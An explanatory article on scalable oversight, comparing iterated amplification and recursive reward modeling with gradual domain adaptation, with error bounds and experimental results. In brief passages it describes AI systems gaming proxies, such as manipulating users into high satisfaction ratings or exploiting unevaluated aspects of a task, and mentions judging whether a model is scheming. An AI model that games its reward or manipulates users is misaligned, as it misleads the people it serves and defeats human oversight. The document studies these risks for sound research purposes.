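# Human judgment as the anchor of iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling

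## Training AI on tasks that go beyond the available human labels

Iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling are two proposed methods for training AI systems on tasks that no person can judge unaided. Both start with tasks that people can judge and move on to harder ones in rounds, with the AI systems from one round helping a person supervise the next. Gradual domain adaptation, a method from another area of machine learning, starts with a labeled dataset and adapts a model through a series of unlabeled datasets to data quite different from the first. All three methods use a small amount of trusted information to guide a much larger amount of training, and in all three an early mistake can carry over into later stages.

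### Where training signals come from

Training a model usually means comparing its output with a reference and adjusting the model to reduce the difference. The most common reference is a label, the "answer" part of an example. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* uses the example of spam detection, where each training message is labeled "spam" or "not spam". The glossary defines ground truth as reality. For a model that predicts whether a first-year university student will graduate within six years, the ground truth is whether the student did. Labels should record the ground truth, but sometimes they don't, because whoever assigned them was careless or misinformed. Checking a model requires ground truth in a slightly stricter sense, as the correct answer established by a procedure that does not depend on the model being tested, so a spam filter's own verdicts can't be used to show that it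 works.

A training signal is any way of evaluating how well a model is doing so that it can learn. Labels are one kind, and rewards, which are numerical scores for a system's behavior, are another. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out that somebody or something has to produce the signal, which textbooks tend to take as given, and that a wrong signal can teach unintended and even dangerous behavior.

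*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where the training signal could come from. For some tasks, a few lines of code can supply it, as in scoring a game of Go. For others, a person can supply it by labeling an image, steering a robot by remote control to demonstrate a task, or judging whether a simulated car drives well. Tasks "beyond human scale" are those that a single person can neither perform nor understand well enough to judge someone else's performance, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network.

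The most detailed example is the choice between two designs for a city's public transit system. A model could learn to imitate people's opinions about the designs, but those opinions may be far from the best available answer. The other obvious source of labels is how well systems do in the long run, but each new data point takes ten years to arrive. The question also contains dozens of smaller ones. Somebody has to estimate capacity at the bottlenecks, likely delays, maintenance costs, and which groups of riders each design would serve badly. Somebody also has to decide how much disruption now is worth how much saving later, which measurement alone can't settle because it is partly a question of values.

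*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) lists several reasons besides size why a person may be unable to judge a result. The material may be extremely technical, like machine code, or it may be a huge array of numbers, like a neural network's internal activity. The effects may also appear late, as when someone introduces a new gene into an ecosystem.

When developers can't get the right training signal, they usually settle for a proxy, something measurable that tends to go along with what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of using user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. The two may well rise together at first, but a system optimized hard for reported satisfaction may score higher by keeping up false appearances or manipulating users into high ratings than by benefiting anyone. This is a case of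 Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The missing signal therefore creates a safety problem as well as limiting what AI systems can learn to do.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. The paper's example is telling whether a picture contains a bus, which people can check reliably even though hardly anyone could write down the rule. Human judgment is "systematically flawed" on what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, such as working out what a body of research implies. Random errors partly cancel out over many examples, but systematic errors recur on the same kind of case, so asking again does not remove them. For example, if a judge always overrates confident prose, the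 model learns to write confident prose. The paper adds that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

The problem has become more pressing as AI systems have improved. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, observe that current systems can solve expert-level problems yet still fail in unintuitive ways, and that their pace, scale and opacity make them hard to supervise. With each new generation, people must also evaluate longer and more complex outputs, often under time pressure. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, conclude that the human at the end of the oversight process is fast becoming its weak point.

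### Two ways to build on a small trusted base

*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) uses the running example of classifying American high school portraits by gender. The labeled portraits date from 1905 to 1935, but the goal is to classify portraits from around 1970. Portraits change over the decades, so a program trained on the old ones will do worse on the new ones. There are plenty of photographs from the years in between, but they have no labels. The method has the program label photographs only slightly newer than those it was trained on, trains a new program on the result, and repeats until it reaches the 1970s.

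A domain is a body of data with its own typical features. Here, the old portraits are the labeled source domain, those from about 1970 are the target domain, and the ones between are intermediate domains. Distribution shift (or domain shift) is the difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. It matters because models typically give meaningful predictions only on data like their training data. If the shift is large, features that worked in the source domain may mislead in the target domain, and *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) notes that transferring them can then do harm.

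A pseudolabel is a label assigned by a model rather than a person. Self-training means training a new model on the pseudolabels that the previous one produced; *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes it as alternating between producing pseudolabels with the current classifier and retraining on them. Gradual domain adaptation commonly applies self-training to one intermediate domain after another. It moves in small steps because the current model still gets most examples right after a small shift, so the pseudolabels are mostly correct and the next model can learn from them. Kumar and colleagues also have practical cases in mind, such as sensors that drift as they age and brain-machine interfaces, where the neural signals can change within a day. Gathering fresh labels each time would be impractical.

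The other approach, recursive reward modeling, keeps a person involved throughout. Leike and colleagues imagine training an AI system to write a fantasy novel. A person would have to read and score thousands of book-length drafts. AI assistants therefore help the person by summarizing the plot, checking spelling and grammar, following how the characters develop and assessing the flow of the prose. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them or judge whether someone else had done them well. The assistants can therefore be trained on ordinary human feedback first, and then used to help judge the novels.

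Recursive reward modeling trains each agent on human evaluations made with the help of previously trained agents. A reward model learns what a person wants from their feedback, then scores an agent's behavior accordingly. Training may need an enormous number of attempts, and the reward model spares the person from rating every one. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Another of their examples is that reviewing a research paper is often much easier than writing one.

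In the basic form of iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller ones, giving those to copies of the current model, and combining the answers. OpenAI uses network security as an example. A person can split "defend a collection of servers and routers" into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. Further splitting eventually produces questions a person can answer directly, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

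A team of one person and several models is slow, so each round also needs distillation, in which a single model learns to reproduce the team's answers. The new model then serves as the helper in the next round, where the team can take on slightly harder questions. Google Research's *From Vision to Language* uses the term in a similar way. It describes a large "teacher" model that first undergoes self-training and then passes its knowledge to a smaller "student" model, and it calls only the second step distillation. In both uses, one model learns to copy something that takes more time or computation to run. In iterated amplification, the model copies a team that includes a person, whereas in self-training the only teacher is the previous model.

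Leike and colleagues regard recursive reward modeling as a form of iterated amplification that learns from evaluations, whereas the original amplification experiments learned from answers. Researchers classify both as scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task. Bowkis and colleagues say it is unclear whether these proposals work for research tasks that are hard to supervise, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

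### What the two approaches have in common

Every chain of training rounds has to start from an anchor, a trusted source of correct answers or judgments that comes from outside the chain and on which all the rounds depend. Researchers in AI oversight and gradual domain adaptation describe it in similar terms. Shi and colleagues say that oversight of AI today "bottoms out in human judgement". Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, design a method that refers back to the labeled source at every step, and they call that link a "semantic anchor".

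In gradual domain adaptation, the anchor is the labeled source domain. In iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling, it is the person's base judgment, meaning whatever the person contributes by splitting questions, combining answers and rating results. Christiano and colleagues explain that a person must take part because nothing outside the process defines a good answer. The person not only supplies facts but also implicitly defines what counts as good by how they put the pieces together. In the transit case, for example, they decide how to weigh one group's convenience against another's.

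Both kinds of anchor are small compared with what depends on them, and both affect later results through models that can be wrong. If the program mislabels a batch of portraits from 1940, its successor trains on those pseudolabels and then labels 1945. If an assistant misses a hole in the plot, the person may approve the novel, and the novelist learns that such holes are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues note that smaller shifts are easier to handle but each can add some error, so many small steps are not obviously better than one large one. They derive bounds on the total error. Leike and colleagues leave open whether, in recursive reward modeling, one agent's mistakes might lead to larger mistakes in the next or a well-designed process might dampen them.

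Researchers who study gradual domain adaptation can hold back the true labels of the target domain, run the chain, and count the errors at the end. Nobody has comparable labels for transit systems. Researchers can therefore use the simpler method to study how errors pass along the chain, but it does not capture how questions get harder in amplification, because the question about the portraits stays the same even as the portraits change.

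Human judgment may not stay informative as tasks grow. It is informative if a reviewer is more likely to approve a correct answer than an incorrect one. If a reviewer approves 80 out of every 100 sound transit plans and also 80 out of every 100 unsound ones, the approvals carry no information about which plans are sound. Amplification and recursive reward modeling are supposed to prevent this by keeping each piece of the work simple enough for a person to judge. But Leike and colleagues expect the person to handle a smaller share of the evaluation with each round, working at a higher level of abstraction and leaving more of the detail to automated systems. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that every piece will become easy, since some will remain matters of judgment on which experts disagree.

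The other question is whether periodic re-checks during training can stop errors from accumulating. A re-check compares the current model's outputs with answers that people have verified and uses the differences to correct the model. This is easy for the portraits, because someone can label a few hundred photographs from 1950 by hand halfway through training. For the transit system, it is much less clear what the verified answers would be, who could verify them, or whether a reviewer who missed a flaw in the first round would notice it in the tenth.

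## What a labeled starting dataset guarantees in gradual domain adaptation

A labeled source domain provides true labels only for the starting data. Kumar and colleagues worked out how much of the accuracy from those labels remains as the data drifts, and later researchers reached different answers by measuring the drift differently. All of the accuracy remains under the most favorable conditions, but under slightly worse ones the guarantee can disappear within four steps.

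### Gradual self-training step by step

In gradual self-training, the first classifier trains on the source labels, and each later one trains on the pseudolabels that the previous classifier assigned to the next domain. Each classifier gives every example a score whose sign indicates the predicted class and whose size indicates the classifier's confidence. Kumar and colleagues round each score to one class or the other before training on it, a step they call label sharpening. Without the rounding, the new classifier would learn to reproduce the old one's exact scores. The old one already does this perfectly, so training might change nothing.

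They also use regularization, which limits how extreme a classifier can become. Their mathematical analysis puts a cap, R, on the overall size of the weights, the numbers by which the classifier multiplies each input feature. Under this cap, an example can get a fully confident score of 1 only if its margin, meaning its distance from the decision boundary between the two predicted classes, is at least 1/R.

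One of the paper's examples shows why the cap and the small steps matter. Each data point has two features. In the source domain, the positive examples are at (1, 1) and the negative ones at (−1, −1), and the classifier uses only the second feature. That feature then shrinks and changes sign, so the positives move to (1, 1/3) and then (1, −1/3), and the negatives move to (−1, −1/3) and then (−1, 1/3). The source classifier gets every point in the last domain wrong, so all its pseudolabels there are wrong and self-training directly on that domain doesn't help.

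In the middle domain, however, all the pseudolabels are still right. With the weights capped at 1, the second feature is now too weak to produce a score of 1 by itself, so retraining shifts most of the weight to the first feature, and the new classifier classifies the last domain correctly. Without the cap, retraining could triple the weight on the second feature instead, leaving every prediction the same, and the classifier would fail at the next step.

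The guarantee depends on several assumptions. First, each shift must be small enough that the examples of each class in one domain can be matched with those in the next without any example moving farther than some distance ρ, which must be smaller than the margin. The smallest distance that allows such a matching is the Wasserstein-infinity distance. Second, every domain must have a classifier, within the cap, that gets nearly every example right with a margin, although it can be a different classifier each time. Third, class proportions must stay constant. If half the portraits from 1930 show girls, half of those from 1960 must too.

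### A bound in which source error multiplies

Kumar and colleagues measure mistakes with the ramp loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer with the full margin, and in between for a right answer too close to the boundary. It is therefore never lower than the ordinary error rate. A single outlier can add an unlimited amount to the more common hinge loss, and they construct a case in which self-training with the hinge loss gets every example wrong after two steps. They add that the hinge loss still tends to work better in practice because it is easier to optimize.

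They prove that after one step, the new classifier's loss is at most the sum of three terms: β times the old classifier's loss, the loss of the best available classifier in the new domain, and a sampling term that shrinks as the number of unlabeled examples grows. Here β = 2/(1 − ρR). An example can cross the boundary only if it started within ρ of it, and every such example already contributes at least 1 − ρR to the old loss. The share of wrong pseudolabels therefore can't exceed the old loss divided by 1 − ρR. The factor of 2 appears because wrong pseudolabels make the best classifier look worse than it is and can also make the classifier that training selects look better than it is.

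Over T steps, the loss is at most β^(T+1) times the sum of the source loss and the sampling term. Suppose unlabeled data is unlimited, each example may move by half the margin (ρR = 0.5), and the source loss is 0.001. Then β is 4, and the bound is 0.016 after one step, 0.064 after two and 0.256 after three. After four steps it is 1.024, which is uninformative because the ramp loss can't exceed 1. Chaining the one-step result without simplifying it gives a slightly tighter bound of 0.341 after four steps, but this also exceeds 1 after five.

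The guarantee becomes uninformative sooner with realistic amounts of data. For a million unlabeled examples per domain, 95% confidence, and data whose typical size equals the margin, the sampling term is about 0.007, seven times the source loss, and the bound is already above 1 after three steps. The bound is useful for showing how errors can grow, but it would rarely certify a real system.

Errors can grow exponentially. In another example from the paper, all the data lies on a line, and the classifier labels everything to the right of zero positive. The negatives are at −10. Nearly all the positives are at 1, but some, say 0.1% of all the data, are at −0.1, where the classifier gets them wrong. In the next domain, another 0.05% of the data moves from 1 to 0.5. The classifier still gets these points right, and retraining on its own pseudolabels doesn't change it. In the domain after that,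 those points move to −0.1, and the error rises to 0.15%. Then 0.1% of the data makes the same two-step move, then 0.2%, and so on. The error rises from 0.15% to 0.25%, 0.45% and 0.85%, nearly doubling every two domains, and by the twentieth domain the classifier gets every positive example wrong.

Any boundary in the wide gap between −10 and −0.1 would be good throughout, but self-training never moves the boundary there because it follows the pseudolabels. The growth is much slower than the bound allows, about 1.4-fold per domain in a case where β is 5. Kumar and colleagues still think another algorithm is unlikely to avoid exponential growth without further assumptions about the data.

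If the source classifier starts with zero loss, every example lies at least a full margin from the boundary. Each example moves by less than that margin between domains, so none crosses the boundary and every pseudolabel is correct. If a perfect classifier also exists in the next domain and there is enough data to find it, the full margin is restored and the same argument applies again. Under these assumptions, the error stays at zero for any number of steps, though it may not stay low if the source loss is even 0.001.

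Self-training can even remove some of the first classifier's errors. Kumar and colleagues also analyze data in which each class forms a round cloud of points. If the first classifier is reasonably close to the best one, the clouds move slowly, and there is unlimited unlabeled data, self-training finds the best possible classifier in every domain. The source labels then only have to show roughly which cloud is which, because self-training uses the shape of the data to correct the remaining errors.

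*Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Saberi, Najafi and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition that separates these cases. Its method trains each classifier to withstand the worst plausible dataset within a certain distance of the pseudolabeled one. The condition depends on the factor by which each round multiplies the previous round's error. If that factor is above one, the error can grow exponentially. In one of the paper's results, the factor is at most two thirds and each round adds a fixed amount of new error, so the total never exceeds three times that amount, however many rounds there are.

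### A bound in which source error enters once

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022) proved a bound of a different form in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, and He, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed it further in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*. The bound adds terms to the source error but doesn't multiply it. The target error is at most the source error, plus a constant times (TΔ + T/√n), plus a term of about 1/√(nT). Here n is the number of unlabeled examples per domain, and Δ is the average shift between neighboring domains, so TΔ is the length of the whole path from source to target.

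The proof starts by bounding how much a shift in the data can change the loss of any fixed classifier. If the classifier's score changes smoothly with the input, and the loss changes smoothly with the score, the change is at most a constant times the size of the shift. Retraining on pseudolabels adds only a sampling error, because the new classifier imitates the old one on the same examples. Each step therefore adds to the loss, whereas in the 2020 analysis each step multiplies it.

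This is consistent with the example in which the error nearly doubles every two domains, because the two analyses measure distance differently. In that example, the number of data points that move keeps doubling, but the longest move stays about the same, and the Wasserstein-infinity distance depends only on the longest move. The newer analysis also allows measures based on the average move. On such a measure, the shifts grow exponentially, and the error grows only in proportion to the distance the data has traveled.

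The bound from He and colleagues isn't tighter in every case, although they call it exponentially tighter in its dependence on T. In the worked example with a source loss of 0.001, if every data point moves by half the margin at each step, the newer bound grows by at least 0.5 per step and passes 1 at the second step, sooner than the older one. If only one data point in a hundred moves that far, the newer bound grows by less than 0.01 per step and remains informative for well over a hundred steps, while the older one still stops being informative at the fourth.

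The newer bound limits how much harm drift can do, but it gives no reason to believe that gradual self-training does better than leaving the source classifier alone. The underlying fact holds for any fixed classifier, so a source classifier that nobody adapts satisfies a similar bound, without the sampling errors from retraining. Kumar and colleagues' analysis does give a reason to prefer gradual self-training, because in their setting an unadapted classifier can get everything wrong after two steps while gradual self-training keeps the error under control.

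### The best number of intermediate domains

If the source and target are fixed, using too few intermediate domains leaves large shifts between them, which produce poor pseudolabels, while using too many allows the small errors from each round to accumulate.

He et al. read the 2020 bound as implying that more intermediate domains always make things worse. That is true if the step size stays the same as domains are added. If the total drift is fixed instead, the 2020 bound also has an optimal number of steps. In the worked example, covering one and a half margins in three steps of half a margin each gives a bound of 0.256, compared with 0.512 for two steps and about 0.336 for four.

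In the newer bound, the path length TΔ is at least the direct distance between source and target, and equals it only if the intermediate domains lie along the shortest path. Adding domains to a path that is already direct therefore can't shorten it, but does increase the T/√n term. Wang and colleagues' formula gives, up to logarithmic factors, the smallest number of domains that keeps the average shift below a chosen limit.

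*Pave Your Own Path* (2025), which adapts models for data in the form of networks, gives a bound that shows the trade-off more clearly. One term grows in proportion to the number of stages, T, as training error accumulates, while another shrinks because each shift gets smaller. Suppose the first term is 0.01 times T and the second is 0.16 divided by T. They add up to 0.17 with one stage, 0.08 with four, and 0.17 again with sixteen. A model that is sensitive to shifts needs more stages than a robust one.

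The 2022 experiments show the same pattern. The researchers ran gradual self-training on four datasets, varying the number of domains and repeating each run 20 times. As they added domains, the target error first fell and then rose.

### The Portraits and rotating MNIST experiments

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on the high school portraits and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They used 2,000 labeled portraits, 14,000 unlabeled ones from the intermediate years, and a target set of 2,000 from 1969 to 1973. They rotated the MNIST digits by gradually increasing angles, from at most 5 degrees in the source to between 55 and 60 degrees in the target. At each step, they discarded the 10% of images the classifier was least confident about.

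The classifier was 98% accurate on new portraits from the source years. On portraits from the target years, it was 75% accurate without adaptation, 77% after self-training directly on the target, and 84% after gradual self-training. The gain on the rotated digits was much larger.

| Method | Portraits, target accuracy | Rotating MNIST, target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 75.3% | 31.9% |
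| Self-training directly on the target | 76.9% | 33.0% |
| Self-training on all unlabeled data at once | 78.9% | 38.0% |
| Gradual self-training | 83.8% | 87.9% |

Self-training on all the unlabeled data at once used the same intermediate images but ignored their order, and it did much worse than the gradual method. Most of the benefit therefore came from taking the images in sequence.

Regularization was essential. When both versions started from the same classifier, removing regularization lowered accuracy from 82.6% to 76.5% on Portraits and from 83.8% to 45.8% on rotating MNIST. Kumar and colleagues' summary reports drops from 84% to 77% and from 88% to 46%, but those figures mix two experiments with different starting classifiers. More data did not make up for the missing regularization. In a version of the MNIST test, the unregularized method reached 56% with 2,000 images and 55% with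 20,000, while the regularized method reached 93% and 87%.

In another test, the researchers kept the same source and target digits but built the intermediate domains by mixing the two, with a slightly larger share of strongly rotated digits each time. Gradual self-training then reached only 33.5% accuracy, about the same as going directly to the target, because the classifier never saw a digit rotated by an intermediate angle. The method needs the individual examples, and not just the dataset as a whole, to change in small steps.

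### What newer methods add

These results date from 2020, and newer methods do better. In *Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) smooth the move from one domain to the next by training on two neighboring domains at once and raising the weight on the later one from 0 to 1 in equal steps. They also refresh the pseudolabels batch by batch, so later batches benefit from what the classifier has just learned.

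The method reached 87.1% accuracy on Portraits and 97.6% on rotated MNIST, which the paper compares with 82.6% and 83.8% for gradual self-training. The MNIST figures are not directly comparable, because the new experiment rotates digits by up to 45 degrees, while the 83.8% matches the result Kumar and colleagues obtained with rotations of up to 60 degrees. A more informative comparison within the paper used four weighting steps and no real intermediate domains. Accuracy on rotated MNIST was 88.1% when the weight rose evenly, 86.1% with random weights and 84.1% with a fixed weight. The method still depends on pseudolabels throughout, and the paper acknowledges that it may fail when shifts are abrupt.

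Huang and colleagues use the original labels more directly, and their method refers back to the source at every step. Their system turns each image into numerical features and learns how those features change from domain to domain. It moves the features of the labeled source examples toward the current domain and penalizes changes that make the original classifier mislabel them. The method reached 87.6% accuracy on Portraits and 97.0% on rotated MNIST. Removing the penalty lowered accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points over four datasets, and by 2.8 on Portraits, so the source labels remain useful well after the first step.

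However, the penalty tests only whether a source example keeps its label after the move, not whether it has moved to the right place. The system could move the features of a girl's portrait from 1920 to where those of boys' portraits from 1970 lie and still avoid the penalty, as long as the original classifier labeled the result a girl. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the source labels become less useful if the class proportions or the appearance of a class change severely.

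Researchers have also begun to generate intermediate domains when real ones are missing. For example, He and colleagues place artificial examples along the shortest path between the available domains. *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* moves source examples toward the target in learned stages, but does not discuss when the field's standard assumptions hold in practice. *ADAPT* (2025) applies Kumar and colleagues' bound to malware detection, where programs keep changing after the detector is trained. It discards examples near the decision boundary, which makes the remaining pseudolabels more accurate but loosens another part of the bound.

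Progress on the portraits has been modest. The best of these figures is less than four points above the 2020 result and about ten below the 98% that the original classifier reached on the labeled years. The comparison is rough, because researchers don't all divide the photographs in the same way.

### What the source labels can and cannot settle

The source labels establish which class is which at the start and let researchers measure the first classifier's error. If the classes stay well apart and move slowly, those labels can be enough for the whole chain of classifiers, as in the two-clouds example. Even then, the guarantee depends on facts about the later data that the source labels don't contain.

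Suppose one year's portraits form two clusters, one of girls and one of boys, and the next year's unlabeled portraits form the same two clusters. The new portraits would look the same whether the girls and boys had stayed in their original clusters or traded places. Kumar and colleagues rule out a swap by assuming that the classes always stay farther apart than they can move in one step. Saberi and colleagues make a similar assumption and note that tracking the classes becomes impossible if they swap.

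Changing proportions cause a similar problem. If one cluster grows and the other shrinks, there may be more girls in the later photographs, in which case the pseudolabels are still right, or some boys' portraits may have come to resemble girls', in which case some pseudolabels are wrong. Assuming constant proportions rules out the first explanation, but the unlabeled data can't show whether that assumption is true.

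The newer bound can't be calculated from the available data either. The shift Δ covers both the inputs and their true labels, and He and colleagues point out that it can't be measured directly when the intermediate domains have no labels. They therefore assume that the data can be represented so that the relation between features and labels stays the same across domains. Under that assumption, the unlabeled features are enough to measure the shift, but checking the assumption would again require labels from the later domains.

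A low training loss doesn't rule out failure either. In the example with two features, self-training directly on the last domain can reach a training loss of zero even though every pseudolabel is wrong, because the new classifier agrees with them perfectly and confidently. Only true labels from the target domain would reveal the failure, so anyone using the method on new data would need labels for some of it.

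## What the human does in iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling

People take part in every round of iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling, unlike in gradual domain adaptation, where they only label the source data before the chain begins. Their job changes from round to round as the models improve, and there is little evidence on how well they do it. The 2018 amplification experiment used no people, and in the main trial with people, a 2021 study of book summaries, a program did part of their job.

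### The amplification procedure

Christiano and colleagues call the human expert H and the model in training X. To answer a question, H asks a copy of X one subquestion at a time, choosing the next after seeing the reply. After a fixed number of subquestions, H decides on a final answer.

X could learn by imitating this team, but it would need far more examples than a person could produce. The procedure therefore adds a second model, H′, which learns to imitate the person. Four processes run at the same time:

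1. H answers sample questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion, every reply from X and H's final answer.
2. H′ trains on these records, learning to predict what H would ask next and how H would combine the replies.
3. H′ takes H's place in the team and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers, learning to give the team's final answer directly.

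H′ needs much less data than X would, because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers. But it has to keep learning throughout, because H's next step depends on X's replies, which change as X improves.

At the start, X answers at random, but H can answer the simplest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then handle slightly harder questions by splitting them into simple ones, and X learns those answers too. If all goes well, X ends up approximating the answers of an exponentially large team of copies of H. X may reach these answers in a completely different way, because it never has to reproduce the splitting.

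Christiano and colleagues compare this to the training of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. AlphaZero improves on its first guess at a move by searching through possible continuations, then learns to imitate the result of the search. The rules of the game determine who has won, which gives AlphaZero an outside measure of success that amplification lacks. If H combines the answers badly, X learns to answer badly, and nothing within the procedure reveals the mistake.

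The central assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy alone. The gain can be small, since X still has something to learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. OpenAI also assumes that the person can identify clear smaller components in any piece of the task and can do very small pieces unaided.

### One question traced to its simplest parts

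One of the 2018 tasks, permutation powering, involves applying the same rearrangement many times. For example, 64 people sit in numbered seats, and a fixed chart shows where the occupant of each seat moves when a bell rings. No two people move to the same seat. The task is to work out where the person who starts in seat 5 will be after 13 bells.

If σ(x) is the seat that someone in seat x moves to at the next bell, the answer is σ¹³(5). H splits such questions by halving the number of bells, with one extra move at the end if the number is odd:

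σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

To find where someone starting in seat 5 will be after 13 bells, H first asks X where they will be after 6. Say X answers seat 40. H then asks where someone starting in seat 40 will be after another 6 bells, and X answers seat 22. For the last bell, H looks up seat 22 on the chart and sees that its occupant moves to seat 17. The team's answer is seat 17, and X is trained to give that answer to the original question in one step.

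X learned to answer questions about 6 bells from earlier teams, which split each one into two questions about 3 bells. H can answer a question about 3 bells without X by consulting the chart three times. Answering the question about 13 bells entirely from the chart would take 13 look-ups, but nobody does them all, because each round splits a question only once and leaves the parts to X.

Christiano and colleagues call a single look-up a primitive question. H looks up the answer in the data instead of asking X, and "immediately receives the correct answer".

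X's mistakes on easier questions cause mistakes on harder ones. If X had wrongly answered 41 to the first subquestion, the second would have started from the wrong seat, and even a correct reply to it would have led to the wrong final seat. Christiano and colleagues found that at each level of depth, the team was slightly less accurate than X was one level below, because it needed several correct replies from X. X was in turn less accurate than the team it was imitating. For example, if X gets 99% of the questions about 6 bells right and its mistakes are independent, the team gets both halves of a 13-bell question right about 98% of the time, and X then learns to be almost as accurate as the team.

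### What the 2018 experiment found

Christiano and colleagues tested the procedure on five tasks of this kind.

| Task | Question | What H could look up | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after many moves? | One move | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of others? | One definition, or one value of the function used | 6,000 |
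| Union find | What label belongs to the group containing this point? | A random neighbor, whether two points are connected, or one point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another? | A random neighbor, or whether a direct link exists | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do all the values matching a pattern add up to? | One value | 10,000 |

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained models in the ordinary way, on correct answers to the full questions, which took tens of millions of examples. Amplification reached similar accuracy with between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. It needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, but it saved the expert's time. At one minute each, 24,000 calls would take a person ten working weeks, while ten million labels would take more than 80 years. They expect realistic tasks to need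 many more calls, because a person's way of splitting questions is much harder to imitate than a simple rule.

In these experiments, though, H was a hand-written program. OpenAI's explanation was that using an actual human "introduces complications". The program split every question by one fixed rule and combined the answers by another, and its look-ups were always correct, so all the mistakes came from the models. The nearest equivalent in gradual self-training is a source classifier with zero loss, the case in which the guarantee is strongest. The experiments show that X can learn from a team that includes earlier versions of itself without the process breaking down. They did not test fallible human judgment, and Christiano and colleagues say they provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks.

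The look-ups also let H check X's work. In the shortest-path task, H asks X for the first stop on the way from one point to another, then looks up whether that stop is next to the starting point and rejects the reply if it isn't. To find a first stop, H compares two suggestions, discards any that fail the same test, and if both pass, asks X which is closer to the destination. H can make these checks on long routes as well as short ones, because H can always look up any single link. Someone comparing two transit plans can look up a bus timetable, but not whether a forecast of ridership in 2040 is right.

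Bowkis and colleagues doubt that every part of a task will be easy to judge. In their example from AI safety research, a judge may have to decide how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether another model is scheming. If the judge gets this wrong, any overall assessment that relies on the experiment may be invalid. Bowkis and colleagues still consider splitting a task useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

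### Recursive reward modeling and its assumptions

In amplification as tested in 2018, H helps produce answers. In recursive reward modeling, the person rates the work of a series of agents, A₁, A₂ and so on, each of which helps the person rate the next. Leike and colleagues want each agent's task to be simpler and narrower than the next agent's.

In the fantasy-novel example, A₁ is the assistant and A₂ is the novelist, and each has its own reward model. The person trains the first reward model by rating A₁'s notes, and the second by rating A₂'s novels with A₁'s help. A mistaken rating of a novel can directly teach A₂ that a bad novel is good, while a mistaken rating of the notes can produce a poor assistant that later misleads the person when they rate novels.

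The assumption that evaluation is easier than production can mean that it takes less labor, less effort or fewer insights. Leike and colleagues also give a mathematical example. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take exponentially long with known methods, but anyone can quickly check a proposed trip. They acknowledge that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare "yes" may mean working out the answer from scratch. They propose asking for an explanation as well, which is typically easier to check than to produce. Whether people find evaluation easier on hard tasks is an empirical question, and the round trip is a favorable case because checking it is purely mechanical.

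Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modeling to formal logic. Training one agent on a person's ratings is like solving "there is an x such that φ(x)", where the agent proposes x and the person checks whether φ(x) is true. Adding an assistant gives "there is an x such that, for every y, φ(x, y)". If x is a novel and y is an objection to it, for example, a good novel is one that withstands every objection the assistant could raise. More levels allow longer chains of "there is" and "for every", which can express almost every formal statement mathematicians care about. Leike and colleagues take this as a sign that the method could cover a very wide range of tasks. However, the analogy assumes that the person always evaluates φ correctly.

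The person must also split up the evaluation without leaving anything out. If nobody assesses some aspect of the result, the new agent may change that aspect in whatever way raises its score on the others. For example, if no assistant checks novels for originality, A₂ might learn to copy successful plots. Omissions do less harm in amplification when X learns by imitation, because a forgotten subquestion makes the team's answer worse but X isn't rewarded for exploiting the gap. But Christiano and colleagues suspect that many important applications would use the team's judgments as rewards, which would bring the problem back.

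Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to split up the evaluation while another looks for missing aspects. The person would then have to judge whether the second agent's criticisms were right. Feedback on the split could instead come from real-world outcomes, which take years to appear for a transit system.

### The shrinking human share

In recursive reward modeling, the user's share of the evaluation shrinks with each level. Leike and colleagues compare the method to a company in which managers evaluate their staff and are themselves evaluated on their teams' results. The user teaches the employees their jobs, teaches the managers how to evaluate employees, and gives the chief executive instructions. No one could do or even check all of the company's work, but the user provides input at every level.

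H's share of the work also shrinks in amplification, until H does little more than coordinate copies of X. Christiano and colleagues expect that a very capable X could eventually take over choosing the subquestions and help combine the answers. Combining answers involves value judgments, so X would then be applying values it had learned from H's earlier decisions.

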